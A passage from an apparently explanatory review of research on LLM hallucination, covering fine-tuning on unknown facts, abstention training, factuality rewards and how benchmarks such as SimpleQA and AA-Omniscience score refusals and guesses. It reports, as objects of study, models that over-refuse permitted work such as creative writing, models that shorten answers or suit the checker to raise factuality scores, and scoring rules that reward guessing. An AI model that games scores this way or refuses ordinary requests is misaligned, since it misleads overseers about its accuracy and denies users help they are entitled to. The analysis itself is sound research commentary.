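| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Fine-tuning only on the facts that the model already recalled most reliably gave worse results than not filtering at all. The model trained on HighlyKnown examples did well on HighlyKnown test questions but answered only 60.1% of MaybeKnown questions correctly, compared with 69.9% for the model trained on MaybeKnown examples. The HighlyKnown model seems to have had too little training in recalling facts it recalled less reliably.

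Questions also change category during training. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown questions only and then sorted all the questions again. Of the 34,426 HighlyKnown questions, 21% had dropped to a lower category. Of the 25,986 WeaklyKnown questions, 31% had risen, although none was in the training set. Some of this movement is random variation between tests, but a filter based on the original model will be partly out of date by the end of training.

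### One filter under different conditions

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a formula to their results that shows how much the value of a filter depends on the experiment:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

Here *K* is the number of Known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and *U* is the same fraction for Unknown examples. For test questions of kinds that weren't in the training set, such as who founded something when the training questions asked where places are, the formula is 36.2 + 3.2*K* − 3.0*U*.

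If a filter removes every Unknown example and the model learns the rest just as well as before, accuracy should rise by 8.3*U* percentage points on familiar kinds of question and 3.0*U* points on new kinds. This assumes that *K* and *U* are still measured against the original size of the training set. For example, if half the original training set is Unknown and the model has learned a tenth of that half, *U* is 0.05 and the gain on familiar kinds is 0.4 points.

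| Unknown share of training set | Unknown examples learned | Gain on familiar kinds of question | Gain on new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 100% | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 10% | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 100% | 4.2 points | 1.5 points |

The main test set had 10,481 questions, so a score of around 40% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. A researcher who stopped training early would probably conclude that the filter has no effect. One who trained for 50 epochs on a dataset in which half the examples were Unknown would recommend the filter, but would rate it less highly after testing on new kinds of questions.

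The formula is only approximate. For the half-Unknown set after 50 epochs it predicts 36.4%, while the measured accuracy was 38.8%.

### When a whole kind of fact is unknown

Gekhman and colleagues kept the share of Unknown examples the same for every kind of question, but real datasets may be less even. A company might fine-tune a model on questions about its own products, none of which appeared in the model's pretraining data, mixed with general questions that the model can answer.

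In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this case with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of these people through further pre-training, then used half of the 2,000 for fine-tuning and half for testing. The other 1,000 people remained unknown to the model.

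Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model for three epochs on questions about all four attributes. In each variant, they used unknown people for one attribute and known people for the other three.

| Attribute with unknown facts | Accuracy on that attribute, all training facts known | Accuracy on that attribute, its training facts unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
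| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy fell by about half on the affected attribute, but by no more than about 3 points on any other attribute. On real questions from EntityQuestions, average accuracy fell from 19.9% to 16.4%. How severe the damage looks therefore depends on the choice of test questions.

Early stopping would not have prevented the drop, since accuracy on the affected attribute also fell by about half after a single epoch. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that Unknown examples are nearly harmless at first, but in those mixtures the model also saw known examples of every kind of question. When Dang and colleagues left known examples of the affected attribute in the training set, accuracy declined slowly until the unknown ones dominated. When they removed the known examples, accuracy dropped sharply even when few unknown examples remained.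 Part of that drop may come from a lack of practice, since the model then saw far fewer questions of that kind.

The order of the examples also matters. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the data. It did almost as well on the invented people as a model trained only on known facts, and better than one that saw the same examples in random order. Studies that use the same examples in a different order can therefore reach different conclusions about how harmful new facts are.

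### Similar wording and similar names

Dang and colleagues also studied how the damage spreads from one task to another. They trained models on reasoning questions about people unknown to the models, such as "Is the number of Hakam Cheng's birth year an odd number?", and tested them on the same kind of questions rewritten to be about known people.

| Test question compared with training question | Shared words or word pieces | Drop in performance |
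|---|---|---|
| Same question | 100% | 25.6% |
| Same meaning, similar wording | 97% | 18.8% |
| Different meaning, similar wording | 89% | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different wording | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different meaning, different wording | 52% | 5.9% |

A question asking whether the year is even differs in meaning from the original question but uses nearly the same words, and accuracy fell more on it than on a long paraphrase of the original. A test set that reuses the phrasing of the training questions will therefore show more harm than one that asks for the same facts in other words.

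The names in the training facts matter as well as the wording. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, kept the question fixed and changed only the names in it. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which countries various invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Accuracy on previously known real places fell 39 points from its peak after the model learned a million facts about places with realistic names, but at most 4 points after it learned a million facts about places with codes.

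In a smaller test with 10,000 facts, the drop was 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 when pieces of code replaced one part of each name, 3.8 when they replaced two parts, and 2.1 for codes alone.

Both kinds of name train the model to answer questions whose answers it can't know, so if the main problem were a general habit of guessing, codes should do as much harm as realistic names. Kaplan and colleagues conclude instead that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things, so learning about Bergadena disturbs what the model knows about Milan. This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing. The model was tested on questions it could answer before fine-tuning, and a new habit of guessing might appear mainly on questions it could never answer.

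### Larger models and other ways to limit the damage

The effect also appears in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the original experiment with equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown examples. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on other HighlyKnown questions ended at 85–86%, compared with 95–97% after training on known examples only. In Dang and colleagues' experiment with invented people, one epoch of training reduced accuracy on the affected attribute by 81% of its original value in Qwen3-8B and by 74% in Qwen2.5-32B. Those models had only recently learned the tested facts, which may make those facts easier to disrupt than ones from the original pre-training. Dang and colleagues leave models of 70 billion parameters or more to future work.

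Kaplan and colleagues tried two ways to reduce forgetting without filtering. Self-distillation penalises the model for moving away from the output probabilities of a copy saved early in training. Attention-only training updates just the layers that carry information between words.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
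| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Attention-only training would look better if a study tested only old facts, because it avoids damaging them by learning almost nothing new. It is fine for teaching only a format but useless for adding facts.

Measured accuracy also depends on which old facts are tested. Training only on known examples gave the best results on HighlyKnown questions, but it reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions to 4–5%, compared with about 14% after standard training on the mixture with Unknown facts. A test set of facts the model barely knows would therefore make filtering out Unknown facts look harmful.

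Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and tracked its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts held out from that dataset for testing.

| Training | Before | After 3 epochs | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.1% | 86.9% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| Attention only | 81.7% | 85.2% | 86.0% |

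Standard training ranks first after three epochs and last after five. Kaplan and colleagues emphasise the 7.4-point fall from the peak, but the final score is only 2.6 points below the starting score, a difference of six answers on the 229-question test.

### Unknown and unsupported claims in real training data

Long answers in instruction datasets mix facts that a model can recall with facts that it can't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, therefore filtered individual claims. They took 3,468 prompts and human-written answers from OpenAssistant, a collection of crowdsourced conversations. A model stronger than Qwen3-4B split the answers into claims and wrote five questions about each claim that required knowledge. Qwen3-4B couldn't consistently recall about a fifth of these claims. The stronger model rewrote the answers without them, or replaced an answer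 with a refusal if too little remained.

Becker and colleagues compared this method, Recall Rewrite, with ordinary fine-tuning and two existing methods. One, UNIT, removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability. The other, the fine-tuning part of FLAME, replaces human answers to factual questions with the model's own answers. All the models then wrote biographies of 500 people.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
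|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite cut the number of unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000, but it also halved the number of supported ones. Its advantage looks much larger on FActScore, which rose from 34.1% to 76.4%. FActScore averages the share of supported claims over all 500 biographies, and this version scores a refusal as 100%. With refusals excluded, the score rose from about 34% to 52%. Even this comparison favours Recall Rewrite, because its model mostly refused to write about people whom the ordinary model got wrong.

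Performance on general tasks fell slightly, with the average over four benchmarks dropping from 69.8 to 68.9. The model followed instructions less often, mainly because it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of which asked for creative writing.

Becker and colleagues varied the share of unknown claims in the training set while keeping the number of answers and refusals fixed. In the biographies the model wrote, 51.8% of claims were supported when it was trained on only known claims, 39.5% when half were unknown, and 39.1% when all were unknown. Gekhman and colleagues found that the harm was linear, but here removing the last half of the unknown claims seems to matter most, perhaps because it makes the refusals in the training set consistent with what the model knows. The model trained on only known claims refused to write 214 biographies, compared with 13 for the model trained on half known and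 half unknown claims.

In some datasets, the answers themselves are unsupported. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, examined dialogue datasets in which people were supposed to base their replies on a supplied text. More than 60% of the replies contained something that the text didn't support, and models trained on them hallucinated even more than the people had. If researchers score such a model by its similarity to the human replies, they reward it for making unsupported claims.

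Checking replies against the source text can remove such examples. Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Thulke and colleagues in which this kind of filtering made retrieval-based models more faithful. But the filtering doesn't remove accurate claims that the model doesn't know, which can also do harm. According to Gekhman and colleagues, FLAME's developers found that a model became less factual when its training answers had been written with the help of retrieved documents. Those answers probably contained more facts that the model didn't know.

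### Training on preferences for factual answers

Fine-tuning can also use a model's own answers, with training that favours the more accurate ones. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) ranked pairs of answers automatically and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The training data covered biographies and medical questions, and the tests used new people and new medical topics. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added DPO to the fine-tuning described above. It used more varied prompts, from OpenAssistant, but the tests still included biographies.

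The standard biography test checks each claim against the person's Wikipedia article. A model trained on biographies, even of people outside the test, can learn to include safe details, such as an occupation, and leave out riskier ones, such as an exact date. This makes its biographies more accurate, but the improvement may not carry over to other tasks, such as explaining a tax rule.

The choice of test prompts can greatly change the measured effect of training, even when the training isn't specific to biographies. Becker and colleagues tested the public versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, after successive stages of training. After ordinary fine-tuning, 30.7% of the claims in its biographies were supported, and it refused 9 of 500 prompts. After preference training and reinforcement learning, those figures rose to 51.8% and 229. On WildHalu, whose prompts cover a wider range of people,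 places and things, the share of supported claims rose only from 77.9% to 78.5%.

Preference training also tends to shorten answers, because an answer with fewer claims usually has fewer errors. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to prevent this in their DPO baseline by pairing answers whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the model could learn to give shorter answers instead of more accurate ones.

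### Reinforcement learning for factuality

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and receives a score for each one. Developers have used this method heavily to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, but it may reduce factual accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had hallucination rates 10 and 13 points higher than comparable models without this training.

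They then designed a reward for factual accuracy:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*W*

*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number that a search-based checker marks as supported. *W* is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. Relevance needed its own term because an early version of the model, when asked who Leon Wildes was, identified him as an immigration lawyer and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

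The weights λ and μ determine how many errors a more detailed answer can contain and still score higher. For example, an answer with 10 claims, all supported, has an accuracy term of 10/11, or 0.91, while an answer with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, has an accuracy term of 40/51, or 0.78. If λ is 0.1, the detail terms add 0.24 and 0.37, for totals of 1.149 and 1.156. The answer with ten unsupported claims therefore scores slightly higher, unless the judge prefers the other one.

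Chen and colleagues report that hallucination rates fell by an average of 23.1 points on six benchmarks, while the number of supported claims rose by 23%. The judge preferred the new model's answers to the original's more than half the time. These results suggest that a model can become more accurate without giving shorter answers. However, the reward used a faster version of VeriScore, the automatic checker that also measured the final results. Some of the gain could come from claims that suit the checker, so a human check of a sample would be useful.

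Researchers differ in how closely their training prompts resemble their tests:

| Work | Training prompts | Test prompts | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Biographies and medical questions | The same two kinds, with new subjects | High |
| FLAME | OpenAssistant prompts | Biographies and other factual questions | Fairly low |
| Chen and colleagues | 4,000 synthetic questions, modelled on real user prompts and on LongFact, a set of questions that need long answers | LongFact, biographies and four other sets | High for LongFact, lower for the rest |
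| Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness* | 2,000 prompts with documents and 2,000 real user prompts | Four factuality tests, a checklist test and creative writing | High for questions with documents, low for the last two |

Wang and colleagues compared several rewards on the same prompts. The strictest scored an answer 1 if every sentence had support and 0 otherwise. Another scored only how well an answer covered a checklist of points that a good answer should include. A third combined support, coverage and a judge's preference. In the next table, "fully supported" means an answer had no unsupported sentence. The last two columns cover tasks unlike the factuality tests.

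| Model and reward | Fully supported | Factual sentences per answer | Checklist test | Creative writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21.4% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| Combined | 27.3% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 20.6% | 19.4 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
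| Support only | 51.2% | 8.6 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Coverage only | 14.9% | 34.5 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| Combined | 38.2% | 17.8 | 9.5% | 5.8% |

The support-only reward is clearly the best for both models by the first measure, but shorter answers could explain much of this result. If each sentence has the same independent chance *p* of being supported, an answer with *n* sentences is fully supported with probability *pⁿ*. Before training, the DeepSeek model's answers averaged 19.4 sentences and 20.6% of them were fully supported, which implies a *p* of about 0.92. With the same *p* and an average of only 8.6 sentences, about 50% of answers would be fully supported, close to the 51.2% that Wang and colleagues measured. The same calculation for Qwen predicts 32%, which would account for roughly half of its gain. These estimates are rough because real sentences aren't independent and answers vary in length,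 but they fit Wang and colleagues' observation that the share of supported claims changed much less during Qwen's training than the share of fully supported answers.

Only the combined reward improved both support and performance on the two less similar tasks for both models. None of the rewards helped with biographies written from memory, where almost no answer was fully supported before or after training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, but a measure that counts only fully supported answers could also miss a moderate fall in the number of errors.

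Other researchers have tied the reward to what the model already knows, as Gekhman and colleagues' results would suggest. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for covering facts that its original version could state correctly, and for making claims that a separate model rates as true. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) bases its reward on the reasoning as well as the answer. For questions that require several facts, an LLM checks whether the evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning, so a model can't earn the full reward by reaching the right answer through false steps.

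## How refusals are taught and scored

A developer can train a model to decline questions about facts it doesn't know, instead of filtering those facts out of the training data. This usually prevents some false answers but also some correct ones, and whether it looks like an improvement depends on the scoring rule.

### Building the training data

The basic recipe has three steps:

1. Ask the model a set of questions that have reference answers.
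2. Keep the reference answer where the model was right, and replace it with "I don't know" where the model was wrong.
3. Fine-tune the model on the result.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) presented an early method for teaching models to refuse. The main version keeps every reference answer and adds "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. A model trained this way still gives answers it is unsure about, so someone has to decide whether users should see them.

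*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) suggests why such training works. When a question is far from anything a model knows, the model tends to give the kind of response it was fine-tuned to give to unfamiliar questions. It produces a plausible name if those responses were names, and declines if they were "I don't know".

The second step depends on how often a model must get a question wrong before the developer labels it "I don't know". Suppose a model gets a question right in 3 out of 10 attempts. A developer who samples one answer will label the question "I don't know" 70% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues call a question Unknown only if all 170 answers are wrong, so under their rule the same question would almost certainly keep its reference answer. Another developer could set the cutoff at half the attempts, which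 would train the model to decline when its chance of being right is below about 50%. Grading errors can also teach the model to decline questions it can answer, for example when exact match rejects a valid paraphrase.

### Labels made for another model

Refusal labels based on what one model knows are partly wrong for any other model. In an invented example, model A can answer 40 of 100 questions and model B can answer 60, including 35 of the same ones. If a developer uses A's labels to train B, B is taught to refuse 25 questions it can answer and to answer 5 it can't.

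| Who can answer | Questions | Training response | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 35 | Reference answer | As intended |
| Only A | 5 | Reference answer | Learns to guess |
| Only B | 25 | "I don't know" | Learns to decline what it knows |
| Neither model | 35 | "I don't know" | As intended |

Thirty of the 100 labels are wrong for B, and most of those 30 teach it to refuse too often. If A were trained on B's labels instead, the wrong labels would mostly teach it to guess. If Kang and colleagues are right, the harm to B could spread beyond those 30 questions, because B would be trained to answer "I don't know" to both familiar and unfamiliar questions, which would make familiarity a poorer guide to when to decline.

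Fine-tuning changes what a model can recall, so labels also become less accurate for the model that produced them. When abstention training with a ready-made dataset fails, the cause may therefore be the labels rather than the method. Repeating the first two steps with the new model would show which.

### Over-refusal and other kinds of unanswerable question

A test of abstention needs both questions the model should answer and questions it should decline. Bang and colleagues include both in HalluLens. The ideal model declines their questions about invented things and answers all of their short Wikipedia questions, so a model that declined everything would get a perfect score on the first task but answer none of the Wikipedia questions. Over-refusal can also spread to requests where factual knowledge hardly matters, such as the creative-writing prompts that Becker and colleagues' model refused.

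Questions can be unanswerable for reasons other than a gap in the model's knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that cover several such reasons. The examples in this table are invented.

| Reason | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | How many fish were in the Atlantic in 1600? | Say that it is unknown |
| Missing details | How long does the flight take? | Ask which flight |
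| False premise | When did Canberra host the Summer Olympics? | Point out that it never has |
| Matter of opinion | What was the best novel of 1975? | Avoid naming one as a fact |
| Outdated information | Who is the current champion? | Warn that this may have changed |

The recipe above produces no unanswerable questions, because all its questions have reference answers. A model could learn to decline obscure trivia and still supply a date for the Canberra Olympics, which never took place. An improvement on new trivia questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to recognise unanswerable questions in general.

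Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 leading models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which the fine-tuning had covered. These results show that abstention is still difficult for models in ordinary use, but measuring how well dedicated abstention training transfers would require testing the same model before and after that training.

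Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested this more directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They found that reinforcement learning on mathematics could cut a model's refusal rate by more than 80%. Ordinary training sets for reasoning contain only problems with answers, so a model is never rewarded for declining. When the researchers made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable, the model regained much of its lost ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems, and the benefit extended to factual questions.

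*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but often fail to abstain when it can't. If so, training has to teach these models to act on a signal they already have, which should be easier than creating one.

### One set of answers, several verdicts

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 40 of them correctly. After abstention training, it answers 34 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 46. The last column of the table shows a sham method that withholds 46 of the original answers at random.

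| Measure | Original model | After abstention training | Random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 34% | 21.6% |
| Share wrong | 60% | 20% | 32.4% |
| Accuracy when attempting | 40% | 63% | 40% |
| Right minus wrong | −20 | +14 | −10.8 |

By plain accuracy, the training made the model worse. By the other three measures, it made the model much better.

Random refusals also score better than the original model on two of those three measures. When most answers are wrong, withholding some at random tends to remove more wrong answers than right ones. Accuracy when attempting stays at 40%, which shows that the method hasn't separated right answers from wrong ones. But a model could score 100% on that measure by answering one easy question correctly and declining the other 99, so it is informative only alongside the number of right answers that remain.

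If the training changed no other answers, it eliminated 40 wrong answers but also 6 right ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 0.15, the two models score the same. With any larger penalty for wrong answers, the trained model scores higher.

### SimpleQA's three grades

SimpleQA's judge grades a response as correct if it contains the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it. A response that contradicts the reference is incorrect, even if the model hedges. A response that neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it is graded as not attempted. If a question asks who wrote a Jack Higgins novel, "I think it was Frederick Forsyth, but I'm not sure" would be incorrect, while advice to search the web would count as not attempted.

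The F-score that summarises these grades still rewards some guessing. For *n* questions, of which the model attempts *a* and gets *c* right, it simplifies to

F = 2*c*/(*n* + *a*)

The original model in the example scores 80/200, or 40%, and the trained model 68/154, or 44%. Refusing at random scores only 28%, so the F-score penalises careless abstention. But one more guess adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice its chance of being right to the numerator, so it raises the expected score whenever that chance is greater than half the current F-score. The trained model would therefore gain from guessing whenever its confidence is above 22%. Even for a nearly perfect model, the cutoff is no higher than 50%, which would be far too low for questions about drug doses.

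### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary grading helps keep hallucinations common. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who choose and tune models by such scores therefore favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra hallucination tests can't offset the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

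They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when *p*, the model's confidence in its answer, is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model's confidence is 60%, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so it should decline.

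The threshold also determines which model scores best. In the example, the original model does best when *t* is below 0.13, the share of the 46 questions declined by the trained model that the original had answered correctly. The trained model does best between 0.13 and 0.63, which is its accuracy on the questions it attempts. Above 0.63, a model that declined every question would beat both. These cutoffs assume that each model gives the same answers at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues want models to decline more often as the threshold rises, so a fair test would run each model at several thresholds.

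One objection is that no single threshold suits every use. A person looking for ideas can tolerate more errors than a pharmacist, but a benchmark with one fixed penalty for wrong answers assumes a single tolerance for error. Publishing results for several thresholds avoids the problem but gives up the simple ranking that makes leaderboards popular.

A penalty also depends on the model being able to estimate its chance of being right. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the penalty can only make it answer more or less often, as in the sham method. This limits how much a change of scoring could achieve on its own, though it doesn't undermine the criticism of right-or-wrong grading.

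Grading is probably only one of several causes of hallucination. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list it alongside flawed training data, the trade-off between creativity and accuracy, and mathematical limits. They prove that every model hallucinates on some questions. However, their main proof counts every output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". If refusals are counted separately, the proof still shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but it doesn't rule out a model that declines whenever it would be wrong.

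### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The prompt tells each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

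With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* questions in total, the three main measures are:

- accuracy = *c*/*n*
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/*n*
- hallucination rate = *i*/(*n* − *c*)

The index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' formula. The hallucination rate is the share of questions *not answered correctly* on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or being partly right. It is easy to misread because the denominator excludes correct answers.

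The next table shows four of the 36 models tested in 2025. Jackson and colleagues report the accuracy figures, the index for Claude 4.1 Opus, and the hallucination rates for the other three models. The remaining figures are calculated from these and are approximate.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of all questions wrong | Index | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 44% |
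| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 42% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 lead on accuracy, Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate, and Opus has the highest index. Haiku's hallucination rate is less than a third of GPT-5's, yet the two models were right about equally often when they answered. A lower hallucination rate therefore doesn't mean that the answers a model gives are more likely to be correct.

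GPT-5 answered about half of the questions wrongly even though the prompt discouraged guessing. A general instruction to admit ignorance is evidently not enough, at least for that model. This doesn't fully test Kalai and colleagues' proposal, because the prompt stated no numerical threshold.

A model that refused every question would have scored 0 on the index and placed fourth out of 36. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer, which would lower the implied confidence threshold for answering from 1/2 to 1/3.

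The grading instructions can also lead to inconsistent grades. If the reference is "100 million", the answer "100.2 million" counts as correct. If the reference is "28" million, "28.1 million" counts as only partially correct because it is more detailed than the reference. A partially correct answer gets no points on the index, but it results in a lower hallucination rate than an incorrect answer would.

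### When the hallucination rate misleads

The hallucination rate can rise when a model answers more questions correctly, because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 30/60, or 50%. If it then correctly answers 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 30 wrong answers, but its rate is 30/40, or 75%.

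Changes in hallucination rate between model versions are hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The article attributes the rise to a greater tendency to answer when uncertain. That may be correct, but the rate would also rise if the model had learned the answers to questions it used to decline.

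At the other extreme, a model can have a very low rate because it answers almost nothing. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, and it belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The same leaderboard gave Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, at 67%, and an index of 43. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 or 43, depending on how much reasoning it used. Artificial Analysis (2026) separately reported a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra with maximum reasoning. If its index at that setting was also about 43, the two models compare as follows:

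| Scoring rule | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 62% |
| Share of all questions wrong | 24% | 19% |
| Hallucination rate | 73% | 51% |
| Right minus wrong | 43 | 43 |
| Right minus half of wrong | 55 | 53 |
| Right minus three times wrong | −5 | +5 |

The two models tie only because a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. A smaller penalty would put Fable ahead because it answers more questions correctly, while the 3-point penalty for a threshold of 0.75 puts Astra ahead because it avoids more wrong answers by abstaining. The gap between the rates of 73% and 51% is also much wider than the one a user would notice, which is between 24 and 19 wrong answers per 100 questions.

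Artificial Analysis describes Astra as hallucinating half as much as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate was 92%. On the same assumption about the index, the share of all questions answered wrongly also roughly halved, from about 39% to 19%. Artificial Analysis adds that the improvement didn't reduce accuracy, which was 4 points higher for Astra. But Astra may know more than Sol, and it might have gained more than 4 points if it had declined less often. Measuring how refusals affect accuracy would require varying how readily the same model declines.

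The choice of questions affects the index and the hallucination rate differently. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 250 wrong, for an index of 35. Removing 300 questions that it answered correctly lowers the index to about 7. The hallucination rate stays at 250/400 because it leaves out correct answers, which is otherwise its main weakness.

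On the new version, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate is only 4%, so it answered at most about 4% of the questions wrongly. But its net score is no higher than 64, so it answered at most about 66% correctly.

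How a leaderboard combines these measures can matter as much as the measures themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in the company's overall index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that refused every question would get no points for accuracy but the full 5 for avoiding hallucination. Based on its 2025 results, GPT-5 (high) would get slightly less in total, with 3.9 points for accuracy and just under 1 for its hallucination rate.

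### Refusals that have nothing to do with ignorance

A model may also decline a question it could answer because a safety rule blocks the subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, retry the questions that Claude Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this combination scored 93.18% and ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56% and the model ranked 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of the other questions triggered a refusal.

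Neither score measures whether Fable declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. AA-Omniscience's grading instructions put every refusal in the "not attempted" category, so without a fallback a model would get the same credit for a blocked question as for declining one it couldn't answer. Artificial Analysis also used the fallback when it tested Fable 5, and about 8% of tasks across its overall index went to Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The fallback avoids rewarding safety refusals as admissions of ignorance, but some of the answers, right and wrong, then come from a different model.

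## Question domain, difficulty and retrieval

Retrieval lets a model look up an answer instead of guessing or declining, but how much it helps depends on the question. If a search finds a useful page for a fraction *s* of the questions, and the model reports those pages correctly a fraction *r* of the time, retrieval can supply correct answers to at most *s* × *r* of the questions. Both fractions are high on a benchmark of well-documented facts, so retrieval can look like a complete solution to hallucination.

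### Short questions with a documented answer

GPT-4o answered only 38.2% of the questions in the SimpleQA benchmark correctly from memory, but models with web search now come close to the highest possible score. That score is about 97%, because Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong. Some of the high scores may come from search results that contain the test answers.

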